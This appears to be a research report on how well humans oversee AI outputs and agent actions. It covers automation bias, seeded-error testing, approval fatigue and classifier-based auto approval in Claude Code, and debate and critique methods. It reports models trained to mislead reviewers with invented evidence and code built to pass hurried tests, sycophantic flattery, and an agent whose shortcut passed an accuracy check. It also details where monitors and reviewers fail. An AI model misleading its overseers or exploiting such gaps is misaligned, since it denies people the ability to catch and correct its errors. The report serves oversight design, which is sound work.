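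Goulas and colleagues think that teachers see strictness in a machine as a sign of competence. Their evidence, ratings that teachers gave after grading, is hard to reconcile with their finding that teachers rated the human grader's ability higher in both versions. Younger, better-educated and more technically confident teachers deferred most to the harsh AI grade, but the differences between groups are uncertain. The study also made the right answer unusually easy to find, whereas real marking comes without a list of correct answers. The researchers accept that ambiguity and time pressure could make teachers either rely on the AI more or judge more independently.

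The teachers had no reason to want a wrong grade, but someone who reviews hiring or lending decisions may have a reason to want a wrong decision. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre with 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. Each professional chose twelve times between two applicants for a job or a loan. The applicants were real people who had earlier added up numbers under time pressure or decided how much borrowed money to return, and the professionals earned more if the applicant they chose had done well.

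One group decided without AI, a second saw recommendations from a model that ignored gender and nationality, and a third saw recommendations from a model that used both and strongly favoured men. The researchers told people which kind of model they had, but people followed both models equally often, in 55% of cases according to a conference summary by Gaudeul and colleagues. Human review did not stop the biased model from leading to discriminatory choices. The model that ignored gender and nationality reduced gender bias but not nationality bias, partly because people overrode it to suit their own preferences.

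The Commission's accounts describe this result differently. The EU Policy Lab (2024) wrote that overseers largely ignored the AI's advice, while the EU Policy Lab (2025) stressed that they followed fair and unfair systems alike. Both descriptions fit. With two applicants to choose from, a coin toss would match a clear recommendation half the time, so matching it 55% of the time is barely better than chance. These reviewers did not trust the AI blindly, but their overrides had little to do with whether it was biased.

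The experiment tested reviewers' willingness to correct bias as much as their ability to notice it. The biased model predicted performance better than the fair one, so a reviewer who corrected for its bias risked earning less. In interviews afterwards, participants said they would put their company's interests before their own view of fairness and asked for clearer guidance on when to override.

### Cognitive surrender

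The most detailed recent figures come from Shaw and Nave (2026) at the Wharton School. *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* uses the term "cognitive surrender" for adopting an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny. They gave people puzzles in which a tempting answer is wrong. In a well-known puzzle of this kind, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Most people first think the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5.

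Some participants could consult a chatbot based on OpenAI's GPT-4o as much as they liked. Hidden instructions made it give the right answer to some puzzles and the tempting wrong one to others, with a short, confident explanation each time. In the first experiment, the 121 people who worked without the chatbot got 45.8% of the puzzles right. The 238 who could use it got 71.0% right on puzzles where it was set to be accurate and 31.5% right where it was set to be wrong.

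Since the chatbot was wrong about half the time, those two scores average roughly 51%. That is about five points above people's usual score, but the average doesn't show that they did 14 points worse than usual when the chatbot was wrong. They would have scored about the same by accepting every answer.

Shaw and Nave recorded how often people who consulted the chatbot then followed its answer. In the following rates from their data, refusing to follow a wrong answer counts as a catch, and refusing to follow a right one counts as a false alarm.

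| Experiment and condition | Detection rate | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| First | 20% | 7% |
| Second, no time limit | 25% | 20% |
| Second, 30 seconds per puzzle | 28% | 33% |
| Third, no reward or feedback | 20% | 12% |
| Third, reward and feedback | 42% | 8% |

In the third experiment, some participants earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer and were told immediately whether they were right. Their detection rate doubled and their false-alarm rate fell, so they became better at telling good answers from bad, not just more suspicious. They still followed the wrong answer more than half the time. Because they received the reward and the feedback together, the experiment cannot separate the effects of the two.

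Participants were also more confident with the chatbot. In the first experiment, their confidence averaged 77%, compared with 65% for people working alone, and it was not reliably lower among those who happened to receive more wrong answers. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports that this suppression persists when the advice is wrong and people have an incentive to be accurate. A review form with a "cannot judge" button may therefore collect fewer admissions of doubt than it should.

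These figures probably exaggerate the problem for a trained reviewer. Nobody had asked the participants to check the chatbot, and its wrong answers were always the ones they were already inclined to give. They also had reasonable grounds for trusting it, since people do not normally expect a chatbot to have hidden instructions to mislead them. Shaw and Nave accept that deferring to a better system can be sensible.

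### When reviewers' verdicts train or test the AI

A missed error does further damage if the organisation uses the reviewer's verdict to train or evaluate the next system. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) had 410 crowdworkers label texts on subjective questions, with or without suggestions from a language model. The suggestions did not make the workers faster, but they made them more confident and pulled their labels strongly towards the model's. When the researchers scored the model against those labels, its performance appeared to improve.

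Training on people's approval can also produce errors that reviewers find harder to catch. Wen and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, trained small language models to earn approval when answering questions about long passages and writing short programs. Reviewers then had three to ten minutes to judge each output. The training hardly improved the models' accuracy, but the share of wrong outputs that reviewers accepted rose by 24 percentage points for the passages and 18 for the programs. Some of the trained models backed wrong answers with selective or invented evidence. Others wrote faulty code that passed the simple tests a hurried reviewer would run.

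That experiment's measurements are now mostly of historical interest, because the models were small and the reviewers had little time. But the mechanism has since appeared in a major product. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days because it flattered users and endorsed their bad ideas. OpenAI said it had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that trials with users had looked favourable. A few expert testers had said before the release that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the quantitative results.

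### Where the findings conflict

Reviewers can also trust AI too little. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) gave professional radiologists an AI's predictions and found no improvement on average, because the radiologists gave those predictions too little weight. The radiologists also treated the AI's reading as independent of their own, even though both come largely from the same scan and tend to share mistakes. This error can make a radiologist too stubborn when the AI disagrees with her and too confident when it agrees.

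Other doctors did rely on faulty AI output. In experiments led by the psychologist Aranzazu Viñas and reported by Digital Health Insights, an AI system wrongly classified fictional patients as more or less sensitive to a treatment. The physicians treated the patients one at a time and saw who recovered, but did not notice that the classification was wrong, even when the treatment had no effect. They did about as well as lay people had in an earlier study.

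It is also unclear whether feedback helps. The puzzle-solvers in the Wharton study did better when they received both feedback and a reward, so the effect of feedback alone is unknown, and these doctors did not learn from seeing who recovered. The form of the feedback may matter, since the puzzle-solvers were told after every answer whether it was correct, while the doctors had to work out the pattern from a run of recoveries. The Parliament Magazine's *AI Act should mandate human oversight tests* describes a further experiment in which people failed to learn to disregard poor recommendations over several rounds. However, it also cites child welfare workers in the UK who did correct an algorithm's erroneous advice.

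None of these experiments followed reviewers through months of work with a system that is nearly always right. Participants mostly judged invented or staged cases for little or no pay, and their wrong decisions harmed nobody. A designer can reasonably expect reviewers to miss a large share of errors when the AI's answer is on the screen, but has to measure to get a more precise estimate.

### Planting known errors

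Airports have for decades measured how often baggage screeners miss weapons on the job. In threat image projection, software inserts an X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb into the image of a passenger's bag. After the screener reports the weapon or lets the bag pass, the machine shows her that it was a test and whether she caught it, and the result goes on her record. European aviation rules also allow the software to show an image of an entire bag containing a weapon, which suits screeners who never see the luggage itself.

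An AI review desk can do the same with seeded errors, which are known faults planted among real outputs. The alternative, having experts recheck accepted outputs, is slow when faults are rare. The reviewer in the first example of this report cut the share of faulty outputs to 0.4%, so an expert would have to recheck 1,000 of the outputs she accepted to find about four faults she missed.

The best seeds are the AI's own past mistakes, because they resemble the faults that reviewers will meet. An example is a scan in which the AI overlooked a bleed that a later scan revealed. But an organisation only has a record of the mistakes that somebody noticed, which are likely to be the easier ones to spot. A designer can fill the gap by asking specialists to put errors into correct outputs, or by having another AI model write plausible wrong ones. The seeds should err in both directions, since the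 Greek teachers responded differently to harsh and generous grades. They should also include omissions, because a reviewer who checks only for false statements will pass a chatbot answer that explains who qualifies for a benefit but leaves out the deadline.

Errors planted to test reviewers measure only whether they catch faults visible in a single case. Such tests would miss the fault in the interview software that gave lower scores to non-native speakers, because it shows up only across many applicants.

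Somebody has to establish that each seeded error really is wrong. A vote among colleagues is weak proof because, as the Hindustan Times commentary points out, five people who share a misunderstanding will agree with one another. A laboratory result, a calculation or the later course of the illness is stronger proof.

Planted cases have to reach the reviewer through the normal queue, at unpredictable moments and with ordinary file names and time stamps. The software must hold back each one after she decides on it, so that a wrong dose she approves never reaches a ward. Staff should know that the tests exist, but not when they are coming.

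A reviewer who handles 200 outputs a day could receive two planted errors a day, or fifty in five weeks. Planting many more would save time, but errors would then be more common than in the reviewer's normal work. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (2005), the psychologists Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner had people look for tools in cluttered images. The participants missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. A later study by Wolfe and others found a similar effect in newly trained airport screeners. Planting many errors can therefore make reviewers more alert, which may be welcome, but a designer who later stops planting them should expect the detection rate to drop.

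### What fifty seeded errors can establish

Suppose a reviewer catches 35 of 50 seeded errors. Her measured detection rate is 70%, but another 50 might have gone better or worse. The Wilson interval, a standard way to express this uncertainty, runs between

[*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)] / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

where *p* is the measured rate, *n* the number of seeds, and *z* is 1.96 for 95% confidence. With *p* = 0.7 and *n* = 50, the interval is about 56% to 81%. To narrow it to about five points either way, she would have to review more than 300 seeds.

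A perfect score also leaves the true miss rate uncertain. A reviewer who misses one error in twenty still has nearly a 5% chance of catching 60 seeded errors in a row (0.95^60 ≈ 0.046), so a perfect score on 60 is compatible with a miss rate of about 5%. As a rule of thumb, the 95% upper confidence limit on the miss rate after a perfect score is 3 divided by the number of seeded errors, so ruling out a rate above 1% takes about 300 without a miss.

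Ranking individual reviewers takes far more data than managers may expect. If one reviewer catches 35 of 50 seeded errors and another catches 30 of 50, the true difference could be anywhere from 29 points in favour of the first to 9 points in favour of the second. Reliably detecting a real gap of 10 points would take about 350 seeded errors per reviewer. Fifty per reviewer are much more useful for judging the whole desk, provided the reviewers do not all see the same fifty.

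The interval also accounts only for chance, not for differences between the seeds and real faults. Suppose that 35 of the 50 seeds were factual errors, of which the reviewer caught 33, and 15 were omissions, of which she caught 2. If half of the AI's real faults are omissions, her detection rate in practice will be about 54%, the average of 94% and 13%. This is below the bottom of the interval, and adding more seeds in the same proportions would not have exposed the problem.

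Seeding can also help estimate how many real faults remain, as the computer scientist Harlan Mills proposed for software in the 1970s. If a reviewer catches 70% of the seeds and finds 14 real faults in the same batch, the batch probably contained about 20 real faults (14 divided by 0.7), of which she missed 6. With the interval above, the total could be from 17 to 25, before accounting for chance in the 14 real faults found. The estimate assumes that real faults are as easy to find as planted ones. If they are harder to find, she has missed more of them than estimated.

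### Scoring right and wrong answers separately

A detection rate means little alone, since a reviewer can reach 100% by rejecting everything. The test therefore also needs outputs that somebody has verified as correct, to measure how often she rejects those. Where possible, the designer should also give some reviewers the same cases without the AI's answer, as Shaw and Nave did. In their first experiment, people working alone got 54% of the puzzles wrong, and people with a faulty chatbot got 68.5% wrong. Most of those errors would have happened anyway, and the chatbot's wrong answers added about 14 percentage points. A hospital that got this result would need better-trained reviewers more urgently than a new screen layout.

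The designer can then compare the reviewer with the deference baseline, which is to accept every AI output. If the AI is wrong in a share *b* of cases, the baseline is right in 1 − *b* of them. Assuming she corrects every error she catches, a reviewer with detection rate *d* and false-alarm rate *f* beats the baseline only if *b* is greater than *f*/(*d* + *f*). With *d* = 70% and *f* = 5%, the AI must be wrong in more than 6.7% of cases for her review to improve accuracy.

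Designers can easily overestimate their reviewers if they make this comparison using the share of faulty outputs in the test rather than the share in real work. On a test with 50 faulty outputs and 50 sound ones, this reviewer would be right 82.5% of the time, compared with 50% for accepting every output. In real work where 2% of outputs are faulty, she would be right 94.5% of the time, compared with 98% for accepting every output. Whether she is still worth having depends on how much more harm a missed fault does than a wrongly rejected output.

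### Review times and override rates

Between tests, most organisations monitor measures that their software already records, especially how long reviewers take and how often they override the AI. These can expose the worst cases, since someone who approves a 900-word letter in eight seconds has not read it. But a long review is weak evidence of careful reading, because the reviewer may have been doing something else. In Schroeder and colleagues' study, crowdworkers took no less time with a model's suggestions than without them, so timing them would not have revealed that their labels were moving towards the model's.

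The override rate counts both correct rejections and false alarms. The reviewer in the first example rejected 555 of 10,000 outputs and caught 60 of the 100 faults. A colleague who rejected every eighteenth output without reading any would have the same override rate but catch only five or six faults. A falling rate can mean that the AI has improved or that the reviewer has stopped looking. Managers learn more from the difference between how often the reviewer rejects faulty outputs and how often she rejects sound ones. If the difference is close to zero, her overrides are no better than guesses. Managers can calculate this difference only for cases where they know whether the output was faulty.

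Confidence ratings can help a little in finding reviewers' mistakes. In Shaw and Nave's third experiment, people who gave a rating 10 points higher had 22% higher odds of being right, but people were no less confident when the chatbot was wrong than when it was right. A manager could use low ratings to choose cases for a second review, but should not assume that answers with high ratings are correct.

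All these measures become less reliable once people's pay or standing depends on them, which is known as Goodhart's law. Staff who must meet a minimum review time learn to leave the case open without reading it, and those with a target for overrides raise needless objections. Seeded errors are harder to game because the easiest way to score well is usually to find faults. But reviewers can also learn to recognise the planted ones, for example because they have seen the case before or because the test patients all have oddly tidy records.

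A designer can check whether reviewers have learned to recognize planted errors by comparing detection rates for new planted errors with rates for those that have been in circulation for months. The designer can also show former reviewers a mixture of real and planted errors and ask which are which. If they do much better than chance, current reviewers can probably tell them apart too.

Airport security also shows the risk of relying on planted images alone. In 2015, ABC News reported that undercover investigators from the US Department of Homeland Security had carried mock weapons and explosives through American checkpoints in 67 of 70 attempts. Seventy attempts is a small sample, but that many failures were enough to show a serious problem. In one case an investigator set off an alarm, and the officer who patted him down still missed the fake bomb taped to his back. Planted X-ray images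 could not have revealed that failure, because they test only the person at the screen.

The equivalent for an AI system is an occasional audit in which experts work through a random sample of cases from scratch, without seeing what the AI or the reviewer decided. Suppose they audit 1,000 cases and find 20 real errors, of which the reviewers had caught 10. The detection rate is 50%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 30% to 70%. If the same reviewers catch 45 of 50 seeded errors, the rate is 90%, with an interval of about 79% to 96%. The intervals do not overlap, so the seeded errors are either too easy or too recognisable, and the designer should plan on the 50% rate until better seeded errors are ready.

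## Deciding which outputs and actions a person should review

A low detection rate may be due to the queue rather than the reviewer. Someone who catches half of all faults in a careful audit may catch far fewer when she has to review a thousand outputs and nearly all of them are sound. Designers therefore have to decide which outputs and actions a person should review and which can go ahead without review.

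### Long watches and rare faults

During the Second World War, radar operators missed more signals the longer they had been on watch. The psychologist Norman Mackworth studied the problem in the laboratory and published his results in 1948. In his best-known task, people watched a pointer step round a dial and reported the occasional double step. Their detection rate dropped noticeably after the first half hour of a two-hour session. In more demanding tasks, detection can drop within five minutes, according to *An investigation of cardiac vagal tone over time*.

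Psychologists call the decline in people's performance during long monitoring tasks the vigilance decrement. Klein and Feltmate (2025) report in *The vigilance decrement* that Mackworth could reduce or remove it with a half-hour break, a telephone call or feedback on performance. Urging people to pay attention had no effect, so reminding reviewers to stay alert probably won't help much.

Lupiáñez, Luna and Smilek note in *Advances in vigilance research* (2026) that researchers still disagree about why vigilance declines over time. A reviewer late in her shift may have become worse at telling good outputs from bad, may want stronger evidence before she objects, or may have stopped looking. In the last two cases she will also raise fewer false alarms, so a fall in false alarms during a shift does not necessarily mean that she is improving.

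People also miss more faults when faults are rare. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner found this with tools in cluttered images, even when people could look at each image for as long as they liked. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, found a similar effect in radiologists at work. Over nine months, the researchers slipped 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into a hospital's normal screening queue. With these included, about 1% of the cases in the queue showed cancer. The radiologists missed 30% of the added cancers. Six of them later read all 100 cases in one session, half of which showed cancer, and missed only 12%. All six found seven of the 15 cancers that the clinic had missed.

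The two settings also differed in that the radiologists knew the later session was a study and that no patient depended on it. But that should have made them less careful then, if anything, so rarity is the more likely explanation. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) attribute such misses to wandering attention, based on an experiment with 60 people.

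The effect is hard to remove. Wolfe and others tried seven remedies, including slowing people down and having them search in pairs. The only one that raised detection of rare targets was short bursts of work in which targets were common and people received feedback. It also increased false alarms, according to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) raised detection without increasing false alarms by scattering known targets through the work. This is another reason to plant errors, though the benefit was largely limited to targets that resembled the planted ones.

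A designer can also make faults less rare in the reviewer's queue by keeping most of the sound outputs out of it.

### Approval fatigue in Claude Code

An AI agent that writes software may run hundreds of commands in a session, nearly all of them harmless. If people have to approve each one, they tend to stop reading the requests, a problem called approval fatigue.

The most detailed figures on this come from Anthropic, which sells the coding agent Claude Code and has a commercial interest in showing that it can safely run with fewer interruptions. Claude Code originally asked users for approval before it ran a command or changed a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93% of these prompts, and a later post, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), gives 97%. When the agent presented a whole plan for approval, users rejected it 39%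 of the time.

If 1% of commands are harmful, a perfect reviewer will approve 99%, so a 97% approval rate does not prove that people are careless. But a quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips permission checks, and 62% of users had at some point either used that mode or told the agent to stop asking about shell commands. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of agents harming people's files. In 80 of them, the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31, the permission prompt showed a command without making its effect clear.

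Anthropic also ran a controlled test with 1,053 paid professional testers, hired through a research vendor for a coding study. They worked in a prepared environment, not on their own projects. They knew they were being evaluated, but not what behaviour the study measured. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which never ran, and recorded whether the tester approved it.

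The testers stopped 143 of the 1,053 dangerous commands (13.6%). Anthropic's classifier, a language model that judges commands before they run, blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). The testers caught about 17% of the commands that came early in a session and about 5% of those that came after 50 or more other prompts, while the classifier did equally well throughout the session.

Anthropic has published only summary figures from this test. The testers may have been careless because they had no code of their own to lose, or more careful because they knew someone was evaluating them. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the fall from 17% to 5% compares different people, and those who got through 50 prompts may have been clicking quickly from the start. Anthropic also gives no false-alarm rate for either side, which makes the two detection rates hard to judge.

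Even early in a session, the testers approved about five in six dangerous commands. Fatigue from that session can therefore explain only a small part of their failure, and shorter sessions would not have solved the problem. The testers may have already had a habit of clicking "approve", or they may not have understood what the commands would do.

### Code review under a productivity target

Human review can also shrink without anyone deciding to end it. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year. A pull request proposes a change to shared code, and a colleague normally reviews the change before it is merged.

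The company reached the target in the tenth month, when about 90% of pull requests were labelled as AI-written. There were 3.1 times as many pull requests as before but only 1.5 times as many reviewers, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. The share of pull requests that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share with an automated AI review rose from about 19% to 84%. The share with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39% to 21%, while the share that a human approved without comment stayed at about half.

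This decline affected all code. When He and colleagues compared changes by the same author in the same month, AI-written ones were no less likely than others to get a human review.

The share of pull requests that the company merged fell gradually from 91% to 85%, and the share that reversed an earlier change fell slightly. He and colleagues treat this only as evidence against a sudden drop in quality. The merge rate is a weaker measure of quality once review has become lenient or automatic, and reversals do not capture faults that stay hidden or code that slowly becomes harder to maintain. The study also covers only one company, which was unusually keen on AI.

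Evidence from other organisations is less clear. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found that, across 224 organisations, people reviewed AI-written changes less often than other changes, by a median of 8.1 percentage points, but the gap disappears when the analysis weights by number of contributors. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) found that changes by four of the five agents it studied drew more comments on average than human-written changes. Many of those comments may not have come from people, though. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) found that agents wrote 72% of the review comments on agent-written changes in popular projects.

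Individual reviewers also seem to become more lenient with practice. In *Habituation at the Gate* (2026), 65% of the reviewers whose approval rate changed noticeably came to approve agents' code more often. The study recommends rotating reviewers and rechecking long runs of approvals.

### A worked example with ten harmful actions in 1,000

Suppose an organisation's AI agents take 1,000 actions a day, 10 of them harmful, and one reviewer has 500 minutes to check them. If she reviews everything, she has 30 seconds per action. With a detection rate of 5%, like that of Anthropic's testers late in a session, she will catch one harmful action every two days on average.

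Now suppose a filter ranks the actions by risk and she reviews only the top 100, spending five minutes on each. The top 100 include 8 of the 10 harmful actions. She catches half of these 8, or 4 a day, because she has more time for each action and the queue is less monotonous.

| What she reviews | Harmful actions in her queue | Detection rate | Caught per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 1,000 actions | 10 | 5% | 0.5 |
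| 100 actions at random | 1 | 50% | 0.5 |
| The 100 that the filter ranks riskiest | 8 | 50% | 4 |

Selection does worse than reviewing everything only if the filter finds fewer than one in ten of the harmful actions, since 10 × 10% × 50% is 0.5. A filter that poor would be worse than drawing the 100 actions at random. The table probably slightly overstates how many harmful actions she would catch in a random draw, because only 1% of those actions are harmful and she would probably miss more than half of the harmful ones.

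The result depends heavily on the invented jump from 5% to 50%. Selection catches more harmful actions whenever

*s* × *d*₁ > *d*₀

where *s* is the share of harmful actions that the filter puts in her queue, *d*₁ is her detection rate on that queue, and *d*₀ is her detection rate when she reviews everything. If selection only brought her from 5% back to the 17% that testers managed early in a session, the filter would have to find 29% of the harmful actions. The radiologists in the mammogram study caught 70% of the cancers in their normal queue and 88% when cancers were common. With those rates, the filter would have to find about 80%. A hospital should therefore be much more reluctant than a software company to let a filter decide which scans a radiologist sees.

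Reviewing everything is also reasonable when there are few cases and each one matters. A person can properly read twenty loan refusals a day, and no applicant then depends on a filter to flag her file as unusual.

Ranking by risk should account for how bad an error would be as well as how likely it is. A 20% chance that an agent deletes a temporary file matters less than a 1% chance that it deletes the customer database. The designer should also consider whether the reviewer could recognise the fault, because reviewing risky actions she can't judge wastes her time.

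Even a good filter can miss harmful actions, and the reviewer can't discover them from the actions she sees. In the example, two a day rank too low to reach her. To find out about them, the organisation needs to check random samples of the other 900 actions. If specialists check 50 of those a day and recognise every harmful one, they will find about seven in 60 working days. They can then estimate that the filter misses about two harmful actions a day, with a 95% interval of roughly one to four.

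By then about 120 harmful actions will have got past the filter, so sampling is a poor way to stop them. It is much more useful for learning how the filter fails. If most of the seven harmful actions found in the sample are emails that sent internal documents to outside addresses, the organisation can add a rule for such emails. Sampling ten actions a day would take a fifth of the reviewing time, but reviewers would need more than a year to find seven harmful ones.

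### Referral, plans and irreversible actions

Some systems refer a case to a person when the model's confidence is low. This saves reviewers a lot of work if low confidence coincides with errors, but it misses errors the model makes with high confidence. It can also send reviewers the cases that they can't judge either.

In the earlier example of yes-or-no questions, the reviewer was 95% right on clear cases and guessed on unclear ones, while the AI was 60% right on both. If she decides the clear cases and the AI decides the others, they score 77.5%. An ideal reviewer who sees the AI's answers would score the same, but this division spares the real reviewer from having to resist wrong answers. If the system refers the unclear cases to her and decides the clear ones itself, they score 55%, which is worse than using the AI alone. An organisation setting a referral rule therefore has to consider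 how reliable the reviewer is on each kind of case, which it can learn only by testing her.

Another option is to have people approve a plan, or a finished batch of work, instead of every step. The 39% rejection rate suggests that Claude Code's users read plans, but it doesn't measure how often they catch problems, because people can reject a plan just because they prefer another approach. Plans may also be easier to judge than single steps, since most approval prompts in commercial products show only a line of raw code, according to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026).

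An agent can also depart from a sound plan. Passi and Singh (2026), in *The Oversight Fallacy*, describe a biology laboratory that asked an agent to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and off. The agent should have calculated averages for each fly and then averaged them across the group, but it used one fly to represent all of them. That fly happened to be close to the group average, so the result passed the laboratory's accuracy check. The researchers discovered the shortcut only when they examined how the agent had done the analysis.

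Reviewing the finished work can catch such departures and reveal harm that no single step shows. An agent might be allowed to read a customer list and to send emails, but not to email the list to a stranger. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) addresses this problem with an approval screen that links each request to the agent's earlier actions and shows their combined effect. Without such help, the record of even a simple job can be too long to check. Passi and Singh cite a system of five agents that exchanged 90 messages, totaling over 7,000 words, to answer one question about the birthplaces of American presidents.

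A designer can also reserve human approval for actions that nobody can undo. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) recommends that permission prompts show whether an action is reversible, so that users do not treat all actions of one type as equally risky. For example, the same command can upload code to a private archive or publish it, and only the private upload is easy to undo. Reversibility helps only if someone notices the mistake in time. A shop can correct a wrong price in seconds, but a thousand customers may have ordered at that price before anyone notices the error.

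### Replacing routine approval with automated checks

Anthropic's auto mode combines several of these rules. Actions that only read information go ahead unchecked. So do edits to files inside the project, because developers can review those later and restore earlier versions. Most other actions go to the classifier. Its quick first stage is set to block too much rather than too little, and it flags 8.5% of harmless actions. A second stage reasons about the flagged actions and releases most of them, reducing the false-alarm rate to 0.4%. The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's actions but not the agent's explanations, so the agent cannot persuade it to approve an action. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the system refers the decision to the user.

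In the tests in Anthropic's earlier post, the classifier missed 17% of 52 dangerous actions that agents had attempted in real sessions. At the error rates from those tests, it would stop about eight of the ten harmful actions in the worked example and wrongly block about four harmless ones. The reviewer with the pre-sorted queue took a full working day to stop four harmful actions. A wrong block also causes little disruption, because the agent usually finds another way to do the task.

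The case for automating routine approval is strong, and data from actual use partly support it. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety system had already flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. However, an AI model graded the harm, and users chose their own mode, so other differences between the groups may explain part of the gap.

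Critics can reply that errors still go unseen under automation, but the filter makes them instead of a person. The 1,053-person test supports this. The classifier blocked 800 commands that the testers approved, and the testers blocked 6 that the classifier allowed. This implies that both caught 137 and both missed 110. The testers caught only 5% of the 116 commands that got past the classifier, so adding them as a second check would have raised the detection rate from 89.0% to 89.6%.

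The classifier's errors also tend to be systematic. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, it identified the danger but wrongly inferred that the user had consented, for example by treating a request to "clean up" a pull request as permission to overwrite its history. Unlike one person's carelessness, which puts her own project at risk, a flaw in the classifier affects everyone who uses it. The classifier may also share blind spots with the agent, since both are Claude models. *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (2026) notes that language models can favour outputs like their own when they judge other models' work.

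The 17% miss rate is based on only 52 cases, so its 95% interval runs from about 9% to 30%. All 52 come from sessions in which an employee refused the action or someone flagged it afterwards, so the test contains no dangerous actions that everybody overlooked.

But a company can fix a classifier much more easily than it can retrain thousands of inattentive users. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, attacked auto mode for Anthropic and shared the attacks that worked. After Anthropic strengthened the classifier, its miss rate across all of Apollo's attacks fell from 12% to 7%. Among attacks Anthropic had never seen, the new classifier caught about half of those the old one had missed and missed about 2% of those the old one had caught.

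Automated checks are therefore probably better than routine approval as most people practise it, but not better than careful review. Anthropic said in its earlier post that auto mode is arguably a step backwards for someone who checks every action carefully, and in its later post it still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), by November 2026 interactive sessions on every plan started in auto mode unless the user or employer had chosen otherwise. An organisation that accepts this default should record what the classifier allows and have specialists check a random sample, because users will no longer see most of those actions.

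## Helping overseers judge what they do not understand

A shorter queue gives a reviewer more time for each case, but the time helps only if she knows enough to judge the case. Anthropic's testers may have approved dangerous commands partly because they did not understand them. Researchers use the term "scalable oversight" for methods meant to let people supervise AI systems more knowledgeable or capable than themselves. Most of these methods use AI to help the reviewer judge. The risk is that she understands the help no better than the original output and trusts both.

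### Critique, decomposition, consultancy and debate

Suppose a purchasing manager with no legal training asks an AI system whether her firm may cancel its contract with a supplier who keeps delivering late. The system answers yes and gives reasons.

One way to help her check the answer is critique, in which a second AI system, or another copy of the first, lists the answer's faults. It might point out that the answer ignores clause 14 of the contract, which requires thirty days' written notice. The manager can then read clause 14 herself. Critique saves her from searching for faults, but she still has to judge whether an alleged fault is real and whether it matters. It also doesn't protect her from faults that the critic misses.

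Decomposition breaks the question into smaller ones that a person can check. Was the supplier late? Does the contract treat late delivery as grounds for cancelling? Has the firm given notice? Does any statute override the contract? The manager can answer all but the last from her own files. She must also judge whether the list is complete and whether the answers together justify a yes.

Errors accumulate when an overseer judges a question in parts. If a question has five parts and she judges each correctly 90% of the time, she will get all five right only 59% of the time (0.9⁵), assuming her errors are independent. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) separates two ways a single check can fail. The check may pass a false claim even when the overseer does it properly, or she may do it wrongly.

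In consultancy, an AI system argues for one answer, and a judge questions it and then decides. Researchers often assign the system a side at random, so it argues for the wrong answer half the time. In open consultancy, the system picks the answer itself, which is very similar to what happens when someone asks a chatbot a question and then decides whether to believe the reply. The judge has to notice for herself what the system leaves out.

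Debate adds a second AI system that defends the other answer, and the two attack each other's claims over several rounds. If one debater claims that the firm can cancel at once, the other can quote the clause that requires notice. The manager need not know about the clause beforehand, but she must recognise that it disproves the claim. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed the method in *AI Safety via Debate* (2018), hoping that lying convincingly would be harder than refuting a lie. Mathematical proofs support this hope only under assumptions about the judge.

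### Experiments from 2022 to 2024

To test such help, researchers need questions that the judge cannot answer but somebody else can. They usually choose questions that experts can answer and lay people cannot, then measure how much closer the lay people get to the experts' answers with AI help.

In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (2022), Samuel Bowman and colleagues had people chat with an unreliable language model while answering exam questions, or questions about long stories they had no time to read. These participants did better than either the model or people working alone.

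In 2023, Julian Michael and colleagues had people debate about stories that judges could see only in quoted passages. Judges were right 84% of the time after debates and 74% after hearing from a single consultant. Many of the errors with consultants occurred because the consultant obscured the relevant evidence. Akbir Khan and colleagues (2024) then used language models as debaters and found that human judges could reach 88% accuracy. Judges also became more accurate when the debaters were more persuasive.

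In both studies the debaters could read a text that the judge could not, so debate helped partly by giving the judge quotations from it. Zachary Kenton and colleagues (2024) tested AI judges on a wider range of questions. When there was no hidden text, debate did not consistently do better than letting the judge answer directly.

OpenAI tested critique in 2024 with CriticGPT, a model that looks for bugs in code. According to *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), CriticGPT outperformed individual people, but a person working with it did no better than CriticGPT alone. A critic that finds more real bugs also tends to report more imaginary ones.

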